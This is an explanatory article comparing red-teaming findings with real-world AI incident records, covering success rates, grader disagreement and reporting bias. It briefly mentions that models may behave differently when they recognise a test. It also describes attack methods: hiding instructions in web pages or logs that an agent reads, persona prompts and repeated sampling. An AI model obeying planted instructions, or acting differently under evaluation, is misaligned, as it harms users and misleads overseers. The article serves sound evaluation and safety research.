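# Red teaming and real-world incidents as sources of data on unsafe AI behaviour

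## What is red teaming, what is an AI incident, and why do they give different numbers?

People learn how AI systems go wrong in two main ways. One is red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose and recording what breaks. The other is collecting the failures that people notice once the public is using the system. Both cover much the same range of unsafe behaviour, such as a chatbot giving instructions for a crime, a car driving into someone, or an assistant inventing a court ruling that a lawyer then files. A red-teaming finding is one unsafe behaviour that the team managed to elicit, while an incident is an event during public use in which an AI system contributed to harm or came close to it.

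Figures from red teaming and from incidents often seem to contradict each other. A developer can report in the same document that its model gave in to one in five hostile requests during a test and that it misbehaved in one in ten thousand conversations. Both figures can be right, because different people produced them by counting different things. Readers go wrong when they treat one figure as though it were the other.

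### Red teaming

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing. Its red teams acted as intruders against classified systems and identified weaknesses that needed repair.

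AI researchers took up red teaming late. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how people might use AI to cause harm, suggested borrowing the practice from the military and computer security, and listed what could be learned from the history of such exercises as an open question. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

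The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developer taking part. A 2023 US executive order on AI used the same words. The government has since rescinded the order, but the definition remains in the glossary. It is a loose definition. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six well-known exercises and surveyed the research literature, and found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, how a team should organise it, or what counts as success. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that people don't even agree on whether to hyphenate the term.

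In a red-teaming session on a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), someone writes a prompt, the text the model will answer, to try to draw out a response that the developer forbids. The model answers, and a grader, either a person or another model, decides whether the answer counts as unsafe. If it does, the team has a finding, and the developer can look for the cause.

Red-teaming prompts can come from experts, crowds or language models. Some developers choose experts in fields such as medicine, law or national security, give them plenty of time, and occasionally let them test a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Others recruit a crowd through a paid online platform or a public competition like the one at DEF CON. Crowds usually work under time limits, and Feffer and colleagues found that some participants kept returning to one kind of harm because it gave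 quick results, which can leave harder areas untested. Developers can also automate the work by having a language model attack another model, or itself, with more prompts than a human team could write. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that current practice mixes manual and automated attacks, and acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

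### Incidents, near harms and issues

The best-known public list of AI failures is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers opened in November 2020 and fill mostly from press reports. Its current rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Harm includes injury, lost money, a damaged reputation and interference with civil liberties. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors do not investigate or rule on every claim.

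Near harm is what aviation calls a near miss. If a factory robot starts swinging dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count that as near harm, because something outside the system prevented the injury. They usually do not count it if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because the safeguard was built in. By the same reasoning, it is near harm when a bank employee stops a victim who is about to send money to a fraudster using a cloned voice.

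An issue is a danger that has not yet led to any such event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* after two years of running the database. By then, reports that described a real danger but no harmful event had piled up in the review queue. They included at least nine reports of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, which the editors were keeping off the incident list until someone documented a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. The split follows computer security, which distinguishes a known flaw in web-server software from a server that has leaked private data. Other bodies use the term "hazard" instead. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event or circumstance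 that could plausibly lead to an incident.

These definitions overlap but don't match. As of July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI incident is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), so two lists can differ in length simply because their editors used different definitions. A count of incidents is also not enough to estimate how likely a failure is. By late 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 300 incidents, but nobody had recorded all the drives, chats and automated decisions that went well.

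### Three people at the same chatbot

Discussions of AI failure often conflate three situations that have little in common except that an AI is involved. For example, a company might have a support chatbot that can change the details on customer accounts.

A tester, working for the company, tricks the chatbot into handing over control of a dummy account. That is a finding. No customer has lost anything, and the company can repair the fault. (Whether a failure of this sort could ever belong in an incident database depends on formal rules; normally it does not.)

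A thief types the same words as a red teamer, gets the same response from the chatbot, and takes over a real customer's account. This counts as an incident because there is a victim.

A customer with no harmful aim asks the chatbot about the refund policy, gets a confident wrong answer, acts on it and loses money. The failure came from an ordinary question, and the customer may never learn that the chatbot was at fault.

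The thief uses the same method as the tester but, like the customer, uses the live system for their own purposes. Researchers loosely call what the thief and the customer do ordinary use. Production traffic, meaning the conversations and tasks that a deployed system handles, includes both, with far more customers than thieves. Atherton and McGregor similarly sort incidents into misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with AI, failure, where the system does something contrary to its task, and security cases, where an attacker exploits the system itself. A deepfake used in a scam is misuse even when the tool that made it worked as its makers intended. They treat these categories as aids to analysis, since one event can fit more than one.

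Distinguishing the tester, the customer and the thief helps prevent two common misreadings. One is to treat the tester's success rate as a good estimate of how often things go wrong for customers, who are not trying to break anything. The other is to treat an average over all traffic, nearly all of it from customers, as a good estimate of how often a determined thief will succeed, even though the thief can pick the weakest point and keep trying. The tester's rate is a better guide to the thief's chances, but an imperfect one, since the two may differ in skill, patience and access.

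### What a rate is

A failure rate is the number of failures found divided by the number of attempts, conversations or users checked. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of their attempts (or of the behaviours they were trying to elicit) that ended in a response the grader judged unsafe. The rate for ordinary use is called prevalence, the share of production traffic in which a given unsafe behaviour occurs.

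In a hypothetical example, testers give a model 100 hostile prompts and it fails on 20 of them, an attack success rate of 20%. The developer then examines 100,000 everyday conversations with the same model and finds the same failure in 10 of them, a prevalence of 0.01%. The attack success rate is 2,000 times the prevalence.

There is nothing paradoxical in this. Suppose that 50 of the 100,000 conversations came from people making the same sort of hostile request as the testers, that the model gave in to them equally often, and that it never failed for anyone else. Then the expected number of failures is

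50 × 0.20 + 99,950 × 0 = 10,

which is what the developer found. One model, behaving in one fixed way, produces both numbers, and the whole difference lies in who was asking.

The same totals could also arise if none of those everyday users was hostile. All 10 failures might have happened to people whose innocent requests confused the model in some way the testers never tried. The model would need better defences against attack under the first explanation and better handling of ordinary questions under the second, so a developer who knows only the two rates does not yet know what to fix.

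The rates measure different things. The 20 failures among the hostile prompts show that the model can fail this way, and a single failure would have been enough to show that. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red teams often offer only an "existence proof", an example showing that a behaviour is possible, and don't try to measure it. The 10 failures in everyday traffic show how often the model actually fails this way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, find that the tests companies run before a release mix the same two purposes. The tests are meant both to put a model under stress in situations that will almost never arise in production traffic and to learn which misbehaviours will arise there, and how often.

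Which question matters more depends on the harm. A failure that occurs in 0.01% of conversations would happen about 1,000 times a day on a service that handles ten million conversations daily. If the failure is a rude reply, the developer can probably live with that. If it is usable help with a weapon, whether the model can provide it at all may be the only question worth asking. Conversely, a 20% attack success rate may be for a request that no real user would ever make.

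Neither figure depends on the model alone. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an evaluation's result depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and by what means) and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four can change the number even if the model stays the same. In the invented test, 100 nastier prompts might have produced a rate of 40%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available to the model can all significantly change the outcome.

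*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight graders over identical model outputs and found that the choice of grader, and of the cutoff for "harmful", could also change the attack success rate. In one comparison, it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models, two attacks and English prompts from a single dataset, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

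Everyday rates also depend on which conversations are counted and on the unit used. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and everything that reached the models through other companies' software, so their rates best describe the traffic that remained. One misbehaviour occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in the GPT-5.4 part of the sample, so the invented rate of 10 is not far-fetched. If the 100,000 conversations in the invented example came from 20,000 people and each failure reached a different person, the developer could accurately report either one failure per 10,000 conversations or one per 2,000 users.

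Developers can use these numbers to help decide whether a model is fit to release. Kaur observes that regulators have begun to treat published safety evaluations as their main evidence for oversight. Insurers can use incident records to estimate the risks they cover, and researchers search them for dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

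## How does a red team produce a finding, and what does its success rate measure?

Before a red team can report a success rate, someone has to choose a harm to look for, brief the testers, collect their attempts and judge which ones worked. The organisers of two large exercises made these decisions very differently and described them in detail.

Anthropic, an AI developer, ran the earlier exercise between November 2021 and June 2022. It paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its language models and released a dataset of 38,961 attempts (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The later one was a public competition that the company Gray Swan AI held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models,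 competing for $171,800 in prizes. The targets were AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them do things like look up a record or place an order as well as write text.

### From a target harm to a graded attempt

The competition's organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. In one, the agent is a medical clerk that can open the records of 100 patients, but its rules forbid it to look up anyone except the current user. The tester tries to get another patient's records. If the agent hands them over, the tester submits the conversation and an automated grader assesses it. Testers could appeal, and experts at the institute then reviewed the difficult cases. Success in this scenario is fairly easy to recognise because the organisers decided in advance what the agent must not do.

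Anthropic gave its testers a much looser brief. It asked them to "make the AI behave badly", offered some example topics, and let them choose the harm. Before starting, each tester wrote a short description of the planned attack. The researchers deliberately did not define "harmful", which they considered too subjective, and relied on the testers' own judgement. They wanted to encourage creativity, but acknowledged that this approach left gaps. Nobody in the dataset tried to get the models to write malicious code, for example, although their training data included Python programs.

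In Anthropic's red teaming, each attempt was a whole conversation, usually of one to four turns. At each turn, the tester saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies gave testers twice as many chances to find a harmful one, and the researchers used the choices to train another model that scores replies for harmlessness. When the conversation ended, the tester rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4.

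On average, testers rated themselves successful about 35% of the time. This rate is per conversation, not per reply, and a four-turn conversation contained eight replies. It also combines attempts on twelve model versions, with 46% of the attempts sent to the one version for which the researchers needed the most training data. About 50 of the testers produced some 80% of the attempts. Some testers, who earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, reused one fill-in-the-blank request for insults with different words in the blanks.

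The researchers then checked the testers' ratings. For each of 1,000 attempts, three other workers read the transcript and rated how well the attack had worked. Agreement between the tester and the three reviewers was poor, at 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised the figure to 0.49, and leaving out the original tester raised it to 0.55.

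Two ways of grading the same conversations led to different conclusions about whether larger models are harder to attack. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. According to the automated harmlessness scores, however, models that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew.

Severity gets less attention than success in both exercises. Ganguli and colleagues tried asking testers how harmful and how usable each reply was, but saw no clear signal in the answers and did not report them. The competition's total counts a leaked medical record and a pharmacy agent's sale of 1,250 vials of insulin at ten times the legal maximum price as one success each, so a success rate based on it does not measure how bad the successes were.

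### What the record keeps

The Anthropic dataset is a good example of a full record. Each entry holds the transcript, the tester's description of the plan, the tester's rating, the lowest harmlessness score in the conversation, the model's size and type, an anonymous ID for the tester, and the crowdwork platform. A sample of 1,000 entries also has topic labels. Most importantly, the dataset includes failed attempts, so anyone can recalculate a success rate or examine which approaches did not work.

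The data are still incomplete. Only 115 testers answered a survey about their backgrounds, and they answered anonymously, so nobody can connect a tester's age or education to what that person found. The researchers did not know which testers had the expertise to judge, say, whether instructions for making a drug would work. The researchers also removed conversations that seemed to contain personal information.

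The organisers of the public competition used its more than 62,000 successful attacks to build a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. They applied a stricter automated grader and then took at most five attacks for each combination of model and targeted behaviour, which left 4,700. The benchmark suits its purpose of trying known attacks on new models, but because it leaves out failed attempts, a model's score on it cannot be compared with the success rate in the competition. On this benchmark, models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one query per behaviour, and after 10 to 100 queries most models had done so on nearly all of them.

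Reports also often omit the red-teaming instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some teams published their instructions in full, others withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. These omissions matter because the wording of instructions can affect results.

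### How much the instructions matter

To measure that effect, Feffer and colleagues used a language model as the tester. They took five real briefs written for people, including Anthropic's, and had a model rewrite each one to name a kind of harm (physical, psychological, or harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed added instructions for making a specific poison. Five briefs, three harms and three levels gave 45 versions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them on five target models. Of these 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results. A different model graded the replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success.

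Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the vaguest briefs, 16.1% with the middle ones and 17.3% with the most detailed. These averages combine opposite patterns. For psychological harm, the most detailed brief worked best, at 22.7%. For physical harm, success fell from 14.6% with the vaguest brief to 12.5% with the most detailed. The researchers' explanation for this fall is that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals in well-guarded models, whereas a vague brief lets some attacks through.

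Other features of the brief mattered too:

| Feature of the brief | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples of attacks | 21.7% | 14.4% |
| An explicit definition of harm | 15.1% | 18.7% |

Length had an odd effect. Short briefs (18.0%) and long ones (19.2%) both did better than those of middling length (14.9%).

The researchers also estimated that the harm named in the brief affected the success rate nearly as much as the model under attack did. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, those changes would raise it to roughly 20% and 21% respectively.

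The examples and definitions came with the original five briefs, so some other feature of those briefs could explain their apparent effects. The main patterns did hold when the researchers repeated the work with a stronger commercial model, once as attacker and once as target. The result is solid enough for automated red teaming. But the testers were language models, which are sensitive to wording in ways that people may not be, so it is still unknown whether human testers would respond to the same changes in the same way.

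*What Counts as Attack Success?*, the 2026 paper that compared eight graders, also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others used one from earlier work or left the definition to the model that did the grading.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Researchers who built on an existing set of harmful requests usually took over its categories of harm and rarely questioned them. Some reused a set because earlier papers had used it, which made their results easier to compare. One participant sampled mostly requests for illegal advice, which he thought more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another deleted 100 copyright requests from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with how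 its makers had labelled them. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews describe academic practice better than the work of company safety teams.

### One competition, three success rates

The tries in an attack success rate can be single messages, conversations or whole campaigns against one harmful behaviour. The competition's own figures produce three very different rates:

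| What counts as one try | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One submitted attempt | About 62,000 out of 1.8 million | About 3.4% |
| One user session | Sessions in which the agent broke its rules | 12.7% on average |
| One targeted behaviour, for each model | Behaviours that testers elicited at least once | 100% |

The organisers report the last two figures, and dividing their totals gives the 3.4%. All three are accurate, so a writer could quote 3.4% to show that agents are fairly robust or 100% to raise the alarm.

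Even the middle figure, 12.7%, depends partly on how often testers chose each of two routes of attack. Sessions succeeded 5.7% of the time when testers typed their attack to the agent, and 27.1% of the time when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or a log file.

Repetition explains much of the distance between a rate per attempt and a rate per behaviour. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is

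1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Competitors learn from what has just failed, so later attempts should do better than earlier ones. The organisers warned that OpenAI's o3 may have a high success rate because it was added late, presumably after competitors had worked out what to try.

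The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If the chances vary, two models with the same single-attempt success rate can differ greatly under repeated attempts. Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests on models A and B, and both fail on 1% of single attempts. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while model B always fails on one particular request and never on the other 99. If the testers try every request 100 times, they can expect to break model A on about 63 requests and model B on one.

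### When two success rates can be compared

This matters because people mostly use success rates to compare one model with another, or a model before and after a repair. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drug trial. Suppose a fair trial with enough patients finds that 65% of those on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the usual treatment. That result supports the new drug. But if the researchers had counted survival at two years for the new drug and at three years for the old, the comparison would be invalid however many patients they enrolled. They argue that red-teaming studies often make this kind of mistake.

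Their condition for a meaningful comparison has two parts. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying quantities be worth comparing at all. To define such a quantity, a team has to state what counts as success, what range of harmful requests its test represents, and what the attacker may do, including how many tries are allowed. The second, measurement validity, requires that the reported rate measure that quantity well. The test requests must represent the stated range, and the grader must apply the definition of success correctly.

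Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against one of Meta's Llama 2 models, compared with 31% for an established method, but the two rates measured different things. The new method sampled 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the older one got a single reply. For a request with a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 replies give a 98% chance of at least one success, so the new method would probably have looked better even if the extra replies were its only advantage.

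Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether repeating a request could work as well as a sophisticated attack. They took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, in which a Llama 2 model had complied with 31% of the unaltered requests when asked once. They asked the same model each request 50 times, with its replies set to be more random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. Of the 17 specialised attacks that Chu's team had tried on this model, the best scored 88% and most scored below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that asking repeatedly works about as well as many sophisticated attacks.

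The choice of requests can also make a rate invalid. One of the "harmful" requests in Chu and colleagues' study was for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without breaking any sensible rule. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the study's ten requests about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category and treated them as a sign of weakness in OpenAI's models.

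### What a wrong grader does to a rate

A grader can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss a real success, or it can flag a harmless reply. Both feed into the reported rate. On average,

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies flagged × (1 − true rate)).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each model's replies correctly. Yet one model appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. This can happen if the grader catches 90% of the first model's real failures and flags 30% of its harmless replies, but catches only 76% of the second model's failures and flags 16% of its harmless replies. Overall accuracy, the figure teams are most likely to quote about a grader, would not reveal the problem.

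False alarms distort the success rate most when failures are rare. If a model actually failed 1% of the time, the second grader would give a success rate of about 17%, and around 95% of the successes it counted would be false alarms.

Automated graders can make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook a safe habit of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, an error they rarely made with other models. Few studies check a grader separately on each model they test.

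*What Counts as Attack Success?* tests how far graders disagree in practice. The researchers sent 520 harmful requests to two of Meta's models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using each of two attacks. The first attack adds computer-generated text to the request, and the second alters the model itself to suppress its refusals. Eight graders then judged all 2,080 replies. One looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers (models trained to sort text into safe and unsafe), and four used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with differently worded instructions. The first author also labelled the 1,040 replies to the first attack by hand.

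According to the author's hand labels, that attack worked on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. The eight graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judged the attack a failure on 918 of the 1,040 replies and a success on 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the author had labelled as successes.

According to one classifier, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against Llama 2 and 1.9% against Llama 3, although the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. According to OpenAI's moderation tool, the rates were 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. The classifier missed 14 cases in which Llama 3 produced misinformation, such as fake news, on request. The moderation tool flagged dozens of Llama 3's refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons.

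A small change in scoring had a similar effect. One grader scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Every grader found that altering the model worked better than adding text to the request, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A reader can therefore probably trust a red-team result that shows a very large gap between two attacks, but has reason to doubt one that ranks two models a few points apart using a single grader. The hand labels may also be wrong, since one person made them using a single written rule.

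Graders disagree partly about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, and two treated it as parody. A grader that checks whether the model followed the request will count more successes than one that checks whether the response could harm someone.

The practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed described trouble judging what counted as harmful. A model may refuse in its opening sentence and then help anyway, or answer a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional ones that would never work. One researcher could not decide whether requests about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Most participants still relied on automated graders because there were too many conversations for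 people to read. One had helped run a competition with more than two million.

### Does a red team need a rate?

The criticism that red teaming lacks agreed standards is largely right about success rates, because published reports often omit details readers need to interpret the rates. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and fuller reporting would not fix that.

But a team looking for new failures does not need a success rate to know that a weakness exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their argument. For example, while testing informally, outside the crowdworker exercise, Anthropic's researchers noticed that a model trained to be harmless would become offensive if they asked it to play a malevolent character. None of the 38,961 attempts in the released dataset shows this type of attack.

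The competition's successes are useful in the same way. Its organisers grouped similar attacks and found some that worked on at least five behaviours and two models with hardly any changes. One simple attack worked on 58% of the behaviours they tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Developers can act on a weakness shared by several models without knowing how often anyone will exploit it.

This defence has limits, because even a single finding needs some definition of harm, or the team cannot tell whether it has found anything. The defence also doesn't cover claims that a new model is safer than the last one or that a particular danger is absent. Finding no failures at most puts a ceiling on the failure rate for the kinds of attack the team tried, and it is weak evidence about harms outside the brief.

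Teams often have to decide early which kind of exercise they are running. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse. A team that may later want to calculate a success rate should therefore, from the start of testing, record every failed attempt, the brief, the number of tries allowed, and the grader and its cutoff.

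## How do failures in ordinary use come to be recorded, and how many are missed?

A red team that keeps good notes knows how many attempts it made and how many failed, but nobody keeps such notes for ordinary use. A failure reaches a public collection only if someone notices it, someone reports it, a journalist, court or company writes it up, and an editor accepts it. Most failures probably never get that far, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many are missed.

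The losses differ greatly from one kind of failure to another. Suppose that in one year robotaxis injure 100 pedestrians, and customer-service chatbots give a million people wrong advice that costs them money. All the numbers here are invented:

| Stage | Pedestrians injured by robotaxis | Customers misled by chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Someone notices that the AI was at fault | 100 | 200,000 |
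| Someone reports it | 90 | 2,000 |
| A journalist writes about it | 60 | 20 |
| An editor accepts it as an incident | 50 | 5 |

The finished list would show ten injured pedestrians for every misled customer, although misled customers outnumber injured pedestrians by 10,000 to one. This is reporting bias, in which people are more likely to notice and record some events than others. If journalists took twice as much interest in chatbots, the five chatbot records would become ten even though chatbots failed no more often.

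### From a failure to a public record

Some people harmed by an AI system never learn that it was involved, so they are unlikely to report it. A class action filed in California in January 2026 alleges that Eightfold AI's hiring software scored job applicants in secret.

Other harms are invisible to any one person. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed the more than 750 incidents then in the database. In one, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to viewers who already doubted the result. Each viewer saw only their own recommendations, so finding the pattern required comparing viewers.

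Invented legal citations are much easier to catch, because opposing lawyers and judges look citations up and courts publish their rulings. *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026) lists 19 new records under errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal documents, and several of them describe courts sanctioning lawyers. When a model invents a reference in someone's private notes, there is no comparable public record.

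According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, some model developers give users and the public no way to report harm, and the forms that do exist don't always include a question about what harm occurred. Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but few people do. By 2024, 96 named submitters had supplied more than 3,300 reports, and most of the top contributors came from civil society rather than from the companies that build or use the systems.

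A failure then usually needs press coverage to be recorded. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, warn that coverage favours events that attracted media or academic attention. So a company that searches the database for failures like those its own system might produce, and finds none, has learned little about its risk. Paeth and colleagues also note that journalists often merge several events into one story and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them.

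Editors make the final decision on what to record. They check whether the event already has a record, and they normally leave out routine outages, errors that nobody relied on, and studies that report a pattern without identifying any particular event. Where they look matters as much as these rules. In 2026, reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton to search back through the country's local press for earlier cases that had received little attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 records added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton cautions against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place, but they do suggest how many cases a similar search might find in other countries whose press the editors have not examined.

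The whole process can take years. One of those 148 records concerns a woman whom Maryland police allegedly arrested by mistake in June 2021 after relying on a facial recognition lead.

### What the annual counts show

The most widely used counts come from Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The AI Incident Database held 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The annual count had stayed below 100 until 2022. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October.

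The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news in many languages and uses software to sort it, without waiting for a human editor. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 over the six months to that date. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025, so the OECD monitor's average is roughly eleven times as high. By September 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in all.

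Neither total is the true number of incidents. Human editors produce more reliable records, according to Stanford HAI, but they work slowly and their coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent events. The OECD's software covers more but also includes more doubtful material. In September 2026, for example, its list included a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security, which described a danger rather than actual harm. Labels on the OECD site show that, for at least some entries, an AI system also wrote the explanation of why the event qualified. Software that classifies news can make the same kinds of mistake as software that grades red-team attempts.

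Both collections also depend on press coverage. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share accounts for growth in AI news, but not for growth in AI use. It would fall in a year with many stories about product launches and share prices, even if AI systems did as much damage as before.

Published counts differ even for the same database and year. The trade magazine Voice&Data (2026) reported 346 incidents for 2025, citing an analysis of the AI Incident Database by Cybernews researchers. That is 16 fewer than Stanford HAI's figure.

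The most likely explanation is timing. Under the rules Atherton and McGregor set out, editors date a record by when the harm happened, if they can establish that, rather than when they entered it. A failure from March 2025 entered in January 2026 therefore raises the total for 2025. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that the figures keep changing, including those for past years.

The database's own lists show that the timing of a count could produce a difference of about this size. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for November 2025 to January 2026 gives the number, title and date of every new record. Record 1328 concerns an event on 3 January 2026, so the editors must have created it in the new year, and presumably the 33 records that follow it too. Of these 34 records, 17 describe events in 2025. A count of 2025 incidents made at New Year would therefore have been about 17 lower than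 one made a month later. This doesn't prove that timing caused the difference, since Cybernews may also have merged or excluded some records.

The 2025 total has kept rising. At least 37 of the records added from May to July 2026 describe events from 2025. If Stanford HAI's count included none of them, the total was close to 400 by August. The most recent year in any chart of these incidents is therefore the least complete, so comparisons with earlier years will tend to understate it.

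A rise from 233 to 362 could mean that AI systems did more harm, that journalists covered AI harm more closely, or that editors got through more material. Probably all three happened. The editors' output certainly grew. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for August to October 2025 covers 101 new records, compared with 148 for three months in mid-2026. Atherton attributes some of the 148 to work on older reporting and to systematic searches like the one for Kosovo.

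Incident counts cannot show which product is most dangerous without some measure of how much people use each one. According to Voice&Data, ChatGPT was named in 35 of the incidents from 2025, while Grok, Claude and Gemini were named in 11 each. ChatGPT could be the most dangerous of the four, or merely the one that people use most and journalists recognise most readily. In most of the incidents, no particular system was named.

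### One record, many events

The word "incident" suggests one thing happening once. Records in the AI Incident Database range from single mishaps to episodes with thousands of victims, as these entries from Atherton's two 2026 roundups show:

| One record | What it reportedly covers |
|---|---|
| A Waymo robotaxi ran over a cat in San Francisco | One cat |
| Waymo robotaxis passed stopped school buses | At least 19 occasions |
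| Deepfake advertisements promoted a fraudulent investment in Sweden | 5,000 investors |
| Discord's automated moderation banned users over harmless images | More than 8,000 users |

Each of these adds one to the annual count. Meanwhile, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart in March 2026, and each crash has its own record.

Editors often have no obviously correct way to divide events into incidents. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families, some of whom lost children to foster care. The database treats the scandal as one incident, though each family's experience could count as a separate one. Its start date is also unclear, because nobody outside the system knows exactly when officials introduced the faulty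 parts of the algorithm.

Chatbots make the problem worse because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, even a rare fault in a popular model can affect thousands of users. If a newspaper reports that a tax chatbot has given wrong guidance, editors will probably create one record, whether the chatbot misled 50 people or 50,000.

Double counting is also possible, because the current guide for editors allows one record for a whole campaign and another for a single event within it, if both are useful to people searching the database. The total number of records is therefore the number of episodes that editors thought worth listing separately, not the number of failures or of people harmed.

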